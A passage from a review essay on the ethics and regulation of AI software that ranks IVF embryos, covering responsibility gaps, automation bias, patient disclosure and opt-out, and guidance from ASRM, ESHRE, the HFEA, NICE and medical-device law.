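*EmbryoProfiler* isn't interpretable in Rudin's strict sense. Its score combines many small decision trees, too many for a person to follow, and a separate method then produces the coloured bars that explain the score. The team warns that these explanations can change a lot when a single feature changes slightly. Rudin objects generally to explaining a black box after the fact, because the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model.

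Heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced a score, have the same weakness. Kritsotaki and colleagues describe one system whose maps mostly highlighted the embryo's outer layer and outline, but sometimes the empty background. A map that highlights the background can expose a bad score, but one that highlights the right place is much weaker evidence of a good score, because the software may still be responding to the wrong thing there.

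So far, clinics don't seem to lose much accuracy by choosing interpretable models. The clearest evidence against this comes from a neural network trained on 19,342 blastocyst pictures, which predicted pregnancy with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a network given only Gardner grades. The pictures evidently contain useful information that the grades leave out. Nobody knows yet whether better measurements that people can still interpret could capture it.

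Interpretability also does less to fix bias than its supporters suggest. Researchers found out whether CHLOE EQ favours male embryos by comparing scores for embryos of known sex, without needing to understand the model. Readable rules help most with a bias that nobody has thought to test for. Even then, someone who learns that a model rewards embryos whose cavity forms early still won't know which inherited conditions delay the cavity.

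### Who answers for a mistake

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when software learns from examples, there may be nobody who meets these conditions, because the programmers didn't write the rules it follows and the users can't predict what it will do. He called this a responsibility gap. Koplin and colleagues apply the idea to a clinic whose software unexpectedly lengthens the time to pregnancy, or leads staff to discard embryos that could have become children.

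Embryo ranking is also a task in which hardly anyone can recognise a mistake in a single case. About seven in ten transfers fail whoever chooses the embryo, and after a failure the patient can't know whether the embryo left in the freezer would have done better. Even a whole clinic may not notice a problem. A clinic that carries out 200 transfers a year, each with a 30% chance of a birth, expects 60 births, but chance alone will produce anything from about 47 to 73 in most years. If bad software cut the chance to 25%, the clinic would expect 50 births, which is still within that range.

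Only someone with results from many clinics could detect such a fall, usually the developer or a large clinic group, so it seems reasonable to make them responsible for looking. Koplin and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, that everyone involved should share responsibility in advance for preventing harm, so that nobody has to look for someone to blame later. Responsibility for an embryo test has already fallen on a company in this way. Monash IVF's patients got their settlement after a comparison of hundreds of results, and no patient had to prove what a particular embryo would have become.

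Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap exists. Daniel Tigard thinks that ordinary ways of holding people responsible, applied carefully, still work when the tool is an AI. A clinic chose to buy the software, a developer chose what to train it on, and both could have tested it. John Danaher accepts that such gaps exist but welcomes some of them. People sometimes have to choose when every option involves a serious moral loss, and he thinks it can be a relief to hand such choices to a machine. This might appeal to the Belgian patients who wanted professionals to choose among their embryos, partly to spare themselves hard choices.

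Koplin and colleagues suggest that patients might also reasonably accept a gap if the software clearly helped them, but for now it doesn't.

### An overseer who has to agree

Clinics usually respond to worries about responsibility by keeping an embryologist in charge, who uses the software's advice but makes the decision and is accountable for it. One problem with this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to advice from a machine.

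In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Maresca and colleagues expect wrong suggestions to pose the same risk with embryos, especially when a model seems very accurate but its users only partly understand it.

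Training might reduce automation bias, but Koplin and colleagues describe a problem that training can't fix. If a system is consistently more reliable than an embryologist, she arguably ought to defer to it, as she would to a colleague with consistently better judgment. But if she ought always to defer, she no longer oversees the system, and Koplin and colleagues think it perverse to hold her responsible for decisions she was obliged to accept. If she instead overrules the system whenever she disagrees, more of her patients' transfers will fail.

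A hypothetical example illustrates the dilemma. Suppose that, given two embryos, the software picks the better one 66% of the time and the embryologist does so 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 47% of pairs. The software will be right in 56% of those disagreements, so the embryologist does best for her patients by always deferring to it, even though she will be right in the other 44%. The clinic then picks the better embryo 66% of the time, the same as it would without her.

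An embryologist can still contribute if she knows something the software doesn't. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict very well which evenings a professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An embryologist might know that a picture is out of focus, that someone has swapped two dishes, or that the patient wants an embryo the software ranks low. Lee and colleagues mention a model that improved predicted pregnancy rates at most of the eleven clinics where its developers tested it, but not at one with a poor microscope, which gave staff there a reason to discount the model's output.

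Meehl and two colleagues warned in 1989 that experts tend to see too many "broken legs", facts that seem to justify overruling a formula, and do worse than the formula as a result. A clinic could guard against this by listing in advance the facts that justify overruling the software, and asking the embryologist to check for those instead of re-ranking the embryos. She would then be responsible for a task she can perform. The dilemma would remain for the ranking itself. Responsibility for the ranking would have to rest with whoever decided that the clinic should follow the software.

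The dilemma assumes that the software is better, which nobody has shown outside studies of past cases. *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking* reports a large lead for the model, but it relies on a kind of test that has tended to overstate how well software performs. Until a trial shows a real advantage, an embryologist has no duty to defer to the software.

Relying on software may also wear away embryologists' skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. After they started, the share of patients in whom they found a growth without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the fall might have other causes. Koplin and colleagues point out that embryologists who lose the ability to grade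 by eye couldn't check a model for bias, take over when it failed, or work at a clinic that doesn't have one.

### Decisions about life and death

In 2022 the heads of the United Nations agencies adopted principles for the agencies' use of AI. Koplin and colleagues report that under one of these, the agencies must not hand over life-and-death decisions to machines. The rule doesn't cover fertility clinics, but many people would accept it for everyone, and choosing which embryo gets a chance to live sounds like such a decision.

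A rule against leaving decisions to machines is easiest to justify where someone may be killed, as with an autonomous weapon. That person seems entitled to have the decision made by somebody who understands what death is, who might show mercy and who will have to answer for the result. If embryos are persons, they may have a similar claim, but then ranking by an embryologist raises most of the same objections. If embryos aren't persons, nobody at the time of the ranking can have such a claim.

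Koplin and colleagues call ranking a life-or-death decision only in a sense, because it concerns the creation of a life, and they leave open how much human responsibility matters for such decisions. In ordinary conception nobody decides which sperm reaches the egg, and nobody thinks the child is wronged because no human being chose. A clinic that drew lots would also leave the choice to something that can't understand it, yet people who value equality tend to regard lots as the fairest method. So if machine ranking is wrong, the absence of a human judge can't be the reason.

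Unlike chance, software applies the same preferences everywhere. If most clinics used one company's model, that company would influence what kinds of people were born in a way that no embryologist could. This is a good reason to watch such companies closely and to avoid relying on a single model, but it would apply equally if the company employed a thousand people to rank embryos by a secret rule.

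Doctors have already let software choose the embryo, in Illingworth and colleagues' trial, with the consent of the women who took part. If births were equally likely whether or not the software and the embryologist agreed, about 70 of the 212 women who had a live birth in the iDAScore group had a child from an embryo that the embryologist would not have chosen. It is hard to see what complaint those children, or the parents who agreed to the method, could have.

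A clinic that set its software to discard every embryo below a certain score would be much closer to ceding a decision in the UN's sense. Nobody would look at the embryo again, and the result would be permanent. A person who reviews each embryo before it is discarded can at least ask whether the picture was good and whether the parents agree.

### Telling patients and letting them refuse

Clinics already use these tools, and Koplin and colleagues say it is unclear how many clinics tell patients. They add that the law in many places doesn't always require doctors to disclose that they have used AI.

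Clinics arguably don't need to tell patients that they use AI to rank embryos. A patient who starts IVF has already agreed that the laboratory will choose among her embryos. Software doesn't obviously change the risks of treatment, especially if an embryologist makes the final choice. Doctors don't tell patients about every instrument they use or every colleague they consult, and an AI score may be no different.

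The case for disclosure is that some patients object to AI but not to a second embryologist. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, because they may have reservations about its bias, opacity or long-term effects on society. Koplin and colleagues think the objection may be particularly strong in a matter as personal as having children. They don't think it matters whether the objection is well founded. Doctors respect an adult Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving blood transfusion, though few doctors share the belief behind it.

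They conclude that clinics should honour a strong objection. In Monash University's summary of the work, Koplin says that clinics that use AI should tell patients so and ideally let them opt out.

The comparison with blood transfusion supports a duty to tell patients about the software better than it supports a right to an alternative. A patient who refuses blood asks the hospital not to give it, but one who refuses software asks the clinic to have an embryologist rank her embryos instead. Koplin and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic may not have an embryologist available, and they leave open whether clinics must keep that option. Choosing by eye now takes staff only a few minutes longer than using software, but the option will be harder to keep if clinics stop training people to do it.

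Patients also lose little by refusing AI ranking, given the trial results. Chang lists as unresolved whether patients should be able to opt out without penalty or pressure. On current evidence, a clinic would find it hard to justify penalizing or pressuring patients who opt out.

Maresca and colleagues want clinics to explain the role of the AI, the kind of data behind its predictions and the limits of its output. For iDAScore, a clinic could do this in a few sentences. It could tell a patient that software ranks her embryos from videos, that the software learned from records of which earlier embryos led to a heartbeat and which ones embryologists discarded, that its score isn't a percentage, and that it has not beaten embryologists in a trial. Some patients might then ask why the clinic uses the software, which may be one reason to require the explanation.

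### What patients and embryologists think

Researchers have asked few people about AI ranking specifically. Chang reports a survey of 200 fertility patients by Cromack and colleagues, in which 55% generally supported AI in medicine and 46% trusted reproductive care informed by AI. With 200 people, either figure could be off by about seven points. The patients wanted AI to support their doctors without replacing them. They also wanted to know when and how it contributed to their treatment, why it ranked one embryo above another, and whether it took account of their own history. iDAScore does not take account of a patient's history, because its only input is the video.

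*Patient perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in fertility treatment* (University College Dublin, 2025) describes another survey, of Irish fertility patients, that covered the use of AI to choose eggs, sperm and embryos. Men were more comfortable with AI than women, and patients feared that it would replace staff and that care would lose its empathy. The general public seems at least as wary. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment.

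These answers are hard to apply to embryo scores because the word "AI" covers so much. The Irish survey also asked about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Someone who imagines a chatbot replacing her doctor has good reason to worry about empathy, but that worry has little to do with software that measures blastocysts in a laboratory and has no contact with patients. In *Two sides of the same algorithm*, a set of interviews with ten Australian patients and ten professionals or regulators, the Monash group dealt with this problem by explaining how the models work before asking about them. With only twenty volunteers, recruited partly through parenting forums and social media, the interviews can show what reasons people have but not how common those reasons are.

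Patients may also need a different kind of explanation from what interpretable models provide. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues studied a tool that estimates patients' chances of success with IVF. They analysed four years of anonymous feedback, then ran a survey and interviews, and found that lay users needed explanations that went beyond the list of factors in the model. A chart of cell symmetry and fragmentation may satisfy an embryologist but leave a patient unsure whether to trust the ranking.

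In the 2025 survey of IVF professionals' use of AI, 59% of the 171 respondents named over-reliance on the technology as a risk. The *EmbryoProfiler* team watched four embryologists from the Tel Aviv hospital use its system to grade twelve embryos. All four liked the coloured explanations and found them most helpful for hard decisions about freezing. As the sessions went on, they relied more on the software's measurements and checked them with a quick look. Three chose the embryo with the highest score for transfer. The fourth preferred another embryo, but briefly reconsidered when she noticed that the software had scored it slightly lower because of its shape. She may have been weighing a good reason or deferring to the score, and a clinic observing her would find it hard to tell which.

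## What professional bodies and regulators have said

Professional societies and regulators have judged embryo-scoring software mainly by whether it leads to more births. A few have also discussed disability, discarded embryos or the quality of future lives, though usually in guidance on other techniques.

### Two American opinions

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine published two relevant opinions in 2026. Its Practice Committee wrote about AI in the laboratory, and its Ethics Committee wrote about polygenic scores.

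The Practice Committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) advises clinics to "proceed with caution". It thinks AI grading of embryos currently benefits only the laboratory's workflow, by saving time and making grades more consistent. The committee wants more prospective studies, including randomised trials, of live births, safety, errors and cost before clinics adopt the software widely.

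One of the committee's reasons is that most studies favouring AI are retrospective, and software has largely failed to beat embryologists in randomised trials. The committee also suggests that a model may work poorly in clinics whose patients and methods differ from those it was trained on, and that grading by eye may already be an excellent test of viability. It notes that many IVF practices routinely use add-ons that have never been shown to raise the live birth rate. It warns of commercial pressure from AI companies and from clinics that advertise unproven benefits to compete with others. Members with a conflict of interest took no part in the opinion.

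The committee reports that Illingworth and colleagues could not demonstrate noninferiority, then adds that their trial showed no harm from AI selection. The second statement is too favorable to the software, because a trial that fails to show noninferiority has not ruled out harm.

The Practice Committee lists three problems that would remain even if the software worked: its black-box nature, the ownership of patients' data, and regulation. It does not mention disability, hidden sex bias or the use of scores to discard embryos.

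ASRM's Ethics Committee is firmer about polygenic scores, advising clinics not to offer them at present. It says the test should be performed only under the supervision of a research ethics board, and it considers selection for traits such as height to be outside reproductive medicine. The committee objects partly because the scores predict too little, but much of its opinion concerns the people whom selection might affect.

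The committee fears that setting aside embryos with certain diseases could contribute to discrimination against disabled people and reduce research funding and clinical experience for their conditions. Andrews and Hibbert had speculated about a similar loss of support in the debate over prenatal testing. The committee also worries that parents might encourage or restrict a child's activities because of a score, and that a child who learns she has a low genetic risk might take less care of her health. Patients pay for the test themselves, so only wealthier families could get any benefit it brings.

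The committee warns that clinics could undermine patients' freedom to decide if they present a ranking as a recommendation. That concern applies equally to implantation scores, though the Practice Committee does not discuss it. A patient who sees 8.7 beside one embryo and 5.2 beside another may feel that the choice is already made, whether the numbers come from a video or from DNA.

The Ethics Committee is somewhat inconsistent about ranking diseases. It worries that test panels create a hierarchy among diseases, yet it asks for tools that weigh the severity of diseases when patients prioritise embryos, which would also require a hierarchy. The committee can reply that parents should set the weights, since it wants the decision to reflect their values. That would rule out a score with fixed weights, such as Genomic Prediction's Embryo Health Score.

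### European guidance on ranking and discarding

In 2023, a working group of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), ASRM's European counterpart, published *Good practice recommendations on add-ons in reproductive medicine*, which contains 42 recommendations meant to give patients realistic expectations. The group advised against using time-lapse imaging to raise live birth rates, though it found no difference in safety between time-lapse and ordinary incubators.

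ESHRE's advice on grading comes from a consensus it wrote with Alpha Scientists in Reproductive Medicine, an international society of embryologists. Coticchio, Ahlström and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Istanbul consensus update* that embryologists in the 1980s called embryos "nice, very nice, or very very nice", and they use more exact terms themselves. They rank only the embryos that staff have already judged usable, and they treat the ranking as one of several factors in choosing which to transfer.

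The group thinks AI "holds great promise" as an aid but should not yet replace conventional assessment, and it cites the trial by Illingworth and colleagues. Only 14% of the 833 people who answered its survey in late 2022 used AI, mostly to assess time-lapse videos. Some members had financial ties to the industry, including one who held shares in a British clinic group and another who had stock options in Alife Health, the maker of Embryo Predict.

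Coticchio and colleagues come closer to the moral question than most professional groups when they discuss poor-looking embryos. In their survey, 44% of respondents treated blastocysts with a C for either the inner cell mass or the outer layer as unusable. Such embryos can become healthy children, although much less often than others, so the group recommends that clinics consider using them. It also recommends a new grade, D, for embryos that are degenerating or have no distinct inner cell mass.

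They then ask whether anyone has established the lower limit of viability and, if so, whether clinics may discard embryos below it in countries whose laws forbid destroying embryos. They cite a proposed framework for identifying embryos that cannot develop, but don't settle the question. Landry and Zucker tried to draw a similar line with their definition of embryo death. The survey shows that a patient's grade C embryo could be frozen at one clinic and thrown away at another, depending on where each clinic draws the line.

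ESHRE also revised its general laboratory guidance in 2026. The draft of *ESHRE recommendations on Good Practice in the IVF laboratory* (Arroyo, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) named time-lapse imaging among the techniques that laboratories now use routinely. A reviewer asked the working group to add several others, including ovarian tissue freezing, advanced sperm selection, and AI software for selecting sperm, eggs and embryos. The group did not agree that "these are routine techniques in the lab" (ESHRE review report, 2026), but its reply was not aimed at AI in particular.

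The draft has only a short passage on assessing embryos. It recommends that staff record who assessed each embryo, when, and what it looked like, and refers them to the Istanbul consensus for the rest. ESHRE's *The Revised guidelines for good practice in IVF laboratories* (2026), which introduces the final version, lists a new section on biopsy and a longer one on sperm among the main changes, but nothing on AI.

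Arroyo and colleagues also wrote that laboratories may freeze surplus embryos, donate them to research or discard them, depending on the embryos' quality, the patient's wishes and national law. They treat quality as a legitimate reason to discard an embryo, but the passage doesn't specify how poor the quality must be or whether a software score is good enough evidence of it.

### The British regulator

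In *Time-lapse imaging and incubation*, the HFEA rates time-lapse incubators black for improving the chances of having a baby, whether an embryologist, an algorithm or AI analyses the embryos. Black means that an add-on has no effect on the outcome. The other ratings are green for good evidence of a benefit, yellow for conflicting evidence, grey for too little evidence, and red for add-ons that may be unsafe or make treatment less effective.

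The rating is based on five studies of moderate or high quality. The regulator's advisers have since discussed the trials by Illingworth and colleagues and by Bhide and colleagues, but its independent statistician has not yet reviewed them. "No effect" is a fair summary for a patient deciding whether to pay, but it slightly overstates the evidence, because trials of this size could miss a small benefit or a small harm.

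As worded, the black rating covers automated analysis only in a time-lapse incubator. It does not cover a program that scores a single still picture, such as Life Whisperer, and a clinic selling one could truthfully tell patients so. The HFEA's scientific advisers now monitor AI in fertility treatment as a separate topic from robotics, so AI may get closer attention in future (HFEA, 2026).

HFEA's *UK fertility regulator launches improved ratings for fertility treatment ‘add-ons’* reports that the regulator and eight patient and professional bodies reaffirmed in 2023 that clinics should offer add-ons only as part of research unless there is strong evidence for them. They also said that patients should not pay extra to take part. The European society ESHRE endorsed their statement, according to its *Treatment add-ons*. But the HFEA cannot set prices, and clinics still sell these tools outside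 research.

The HFEA makes judgments about future lives when it licenses genetic tests. Clinics may test embryos for an inherited condition only if the HFEA has accepted that the condition is serious enough. It has approved more than a thousand conditions, and it invites people who live with a condition to comment before it decides. Asch would have objected to any list of approved conditions, however carefully the HFEA compiled it. An image score needs no such approval, although it may also rank some embryos lower because of their chromosomes.

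### The NICE guideline

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England. Its guideline *Procedures used during in vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, dated 31 March 2026, makes one recommendation under the heading of embryo selection, which is that clinics should not offer chromosome testing to improve live birth rates. The recommendation does not address disability or the choice of which children are born.

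NICE's draft evidence review, *Embryo selection guided by continuous time-lapse sequence as a treatment add-on* (2025), explains why its committee considered AI and time-lapse selection but made no recommendation on either. The committee found no worthwhile benefit from choosing embryos this way and inferred that it would be a poor use of NHS money. But it didn't want to discourage the use of time-lapse incubators, which many NHS laboratories have and which may be good for growing embryos even if the images don't help staff choose between them. Members also expected AI to improve as developers gained more data, but thought it premature to specify the research needed.

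The committee relied on the HFEA's ratings and a Cochrane review instead of searching the evidence again. Its reviewers gave the HFEA's evidence statements 4% for editorial independence, because the HFEA had published little about funding and nothing about its advisers' competing interests. The committee attributed the low marks mainly to the scoring tool, which was designed for full guidelines, but publishing the advisers' competing interests would be easy and would help patients trust the ratings.

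Other NICE recommendations depend on embryo quality. A woman under 37 in her second full IVF cycle should have one embryo transferred if she has a "top-quality" one, and clinics may consider two if she doesn't. NICE also tells clinics to offer to freeze any remaining "good-quality" embryos. If a clinic used software to grade embryos, the grades would influence a patient's chance of twins and determine which embryos the clinic offered to freeze.

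Sarah Norcross, director of the fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, doubted that NICE's draft fertility guideline would change much. In BioNews' *NICE publishes draft update to fertility guideline*, she called the guideline's criticism of add-ons "something of a distraction" because, in her view, add-ons are mainly a problem in private clinics.

### Software as a medical device

American and European regulators treat embryo-scoring software as a medical device, so a company has to show that its product is safe and works as claimed.

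In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for devices that analyse images to help staff choose among embryos they already consider suitable for transfer or freezing. It did so when it allowed the sale of Eeva, the program that embryologists later used in the SelecTIMO trial. The category covers ranking embryos but not deciding which to discard. However, the FDA regulates what companies sell and generally leaves doctors free to use a product in other ways.

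To get FDA clearance, a company usually has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. It doesn't have to show that the product increases live births. The FDA's clearance of CHLOE Blast and Embryo Predict therefore doesn't contradict ASRM's advice to be cautious, though an advertisement that mentions only the clearance may give patients a different impression.

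The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products that support conception. An independent assessor generally has to approve software that informs treatment decisions before the company can apply the CE mark and sell it. The assessor checks the evidence for the software's stated purpose, but the company need not show in a randomised trial that the software outperforms embryologists. iDAScore has the CE mark although it did not pass its noninferiority test. EU and British rules are looser for devices that a health institution makes for its own patients, so a clinic's in-house program may get less outside scrutiny than one it buys.

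The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add duties for AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. Developers will have to control the quality of their training data and design their systems so that a person can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. This oversight requirement doesn't help an embryologist who ought to defer to software because it is more accurate than she is.

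European law mentions selection, but in terms that hardly affect embryo scores. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". The official explanation gives examples such as forced sterilisation, which suggests that the drafters had organised programmes in mind, not couples in a clinic. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids using fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex. The ban covers only treatment given for that purpose, so a model that favours male embryos without anyone intending it would probably not breach the ban.

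The ethical guidelines for clinics from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council restrict genetic testing of embryos mainly to detecting conditions that would severely limit the future person's quality of life and to improving the chance of a live birth. An implantation score fits the second aim. On AI, the president of the Fertility Society of Australia and New Zealand has said that embryologists make the final decision. Patients therefore know who is accountable, but the score can still sway the embryologist's decision.

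### Prices and marketing in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands have very different practices despite similar evidence. Van Blarikom and Perrotta compared how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in the two countries describe AI in IVF. According to King's Global Affairs, they found a division between publicly and privately run clinics as well as between countries.

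Dutch authorities cap the price of IVF, and insurers pay only for care that is proven effective. Many clinics justify their caution by referring patients to a large Dutch trial in which time-lapse software did not raise pregnancy rates. They also have a commercial reason to cite it, since about 2,000 Dutch patients a year go abroad seeking better odds. Clinics owned by an international fertility network are an exception, and complain that the Dutch system is too rigid.

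British clinics more often present AI as a new kind of medicine, in which large datasets replace slow and expensive trials. Van Blarikom and Perrotta argue that this lets clinics rely on their own figures instead of independent evidence. The group that charges £995 a cycle for its in-house tool supports it with retrospective studies by its own staff, which show only a marginal gain. Most British clinic websites in the sample still showed an older, more favourable HFEA rating of time-lapse imaging after the regulator had downgraded it.

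These arguments predate the current software. In *The trouble with IVF and randomised control trials*, Perrotta and Geampana (2020) examined how British professionals justified time-lapse imaging when there was little evidence for it. In The Independent's *Costly add-on offered by IVF clinics*, Norcross recalled more than a decade of claims that choosing embryos by time-lapse imaging could raise the chance of a birth by 50% or more. More recently, The Times reported that AI could raise the chance of a healthy pregnancy by as much as 30%, but van Blarikom and Perrotta found no support for that figure.

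Patients can judge the £995 fee by comparing it with the price of more treatment, as the HFEA suggests. A self-funded British cycle costs around £12,000, so the fee is about a twelfth of the price of another cycle. If a cycle gives a patient a 30% chance of a baby, the software would have to raise that chance by about 2.5 percentage points to be equally good value. The trial by Illingworth and colleagues doesn't exclude a gain of that size, but there is no good reason to expect one, because the embryologists did slightly better than the software. The comparison matters only to patients who might pay for another cycle. Someone who can afford just one might reasonably value a small gain more highly, if there were evidence of it.

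Van Blarikom and Perrotta also ask why patients should pay for software that mainly saves embryologists time. They point out that companies build these products from images of patients' embryos and then charge patients for them. Dutch success rates are no worse than British ones, so Dutch patients don't appear to be worse off without the software.

### Whether this advice answers the moral objection

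None of these bodies explains why ranking embryos by score is compatible with respect for a potential life, so their advice does not address the objection of someone who believes that embryos are persons. ASRM and ESHRE represent people who already accept that clinics create, freeze and discard embryos, and their committees have no special authority on when a person begins. It is reasonable for them not to argue with George and Tollefsen in a paper about laboratory methods.

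Measuring effectiveness also involves a moral choice. The HFEA and NICE judge selection methods mainly by pregnancies and live births, so an embryo that is never transferred affects their ratings only if the patient misses out on having a baby as a result. This view is defensible if embryos are not persons, but both bodies adopt it without discussing it.

A more practical weakness is that the current advice depends on the software's poor results, so the main reason for caution will weaken if the Brussels trial shows that iDAScore spares patients some transfers. Clinics would still need to know whether they may discard embryos because of a score, how developers should check for bias by sex or disability, and what to tell patients. ASRM's Ethics Committee could examine these questions about image scores without settling the embryo's moral status, as it did when it discussed disability, directive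 ranking and the interests of future children.

### Leaving the decision to patients

Since people disagree about what an embryo is, a regulator might reasonably ensure that patients have accurate information and let them choose, so that those who think embryo scoring disrespectful could refuse it. The HFEA finds that time-lapse imaging adds no known risk for patients or their children, and notes that some patients may find it reassuring to know how their embryos are developing. Care Fertility, a British clinic group, tells patients in its guide *IVF add-ons* that it is "completely understandable to want to explore every option that might help", but also stresses the need for clear information.

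NICE's *Fertility clinics must end unproven treatments* cites an HFEA survey in which only 37% of patients said their clinic had explained the risks of add-ons. Van Blarikom and Perrotta doubt that better information would be enough, because hope and the fear of later regret influence patients more than evidence does. According to King's Global Affairs, one British clinic claims that buying an add-on could help patients by giving them a sense of control. In the Netherlands, people widely regard a menu of paid extras as morally dubious because it separates patients who can pay from those who can't.

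An individual patient cannot tell whether a model scores male embryos higher or embryos with a particular condition lower, and her own choice barely affects how many boys or children with that condition are born. In its opinion on polygenic scores, ASRM's Ethics Committee wants clinics to respect individuals' choices but holds that autonomy "alone is not a sufficient justification" for widespread use of an unsettled technology.

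Patients therefore seem the right people to decide whether software ranks their embryos and whether a clinic discards any of them, but not to judge whether a product works or is biased. Regulators and professional bodies are better placed to make that judgment and to stop clinics charging for unproven benefits. The British consensus statement of 2023 already comes close to this division of responsibility. If clinics followed it, a patient could still have her embryos scored by unproven software, but only in a study and at no extra cost.
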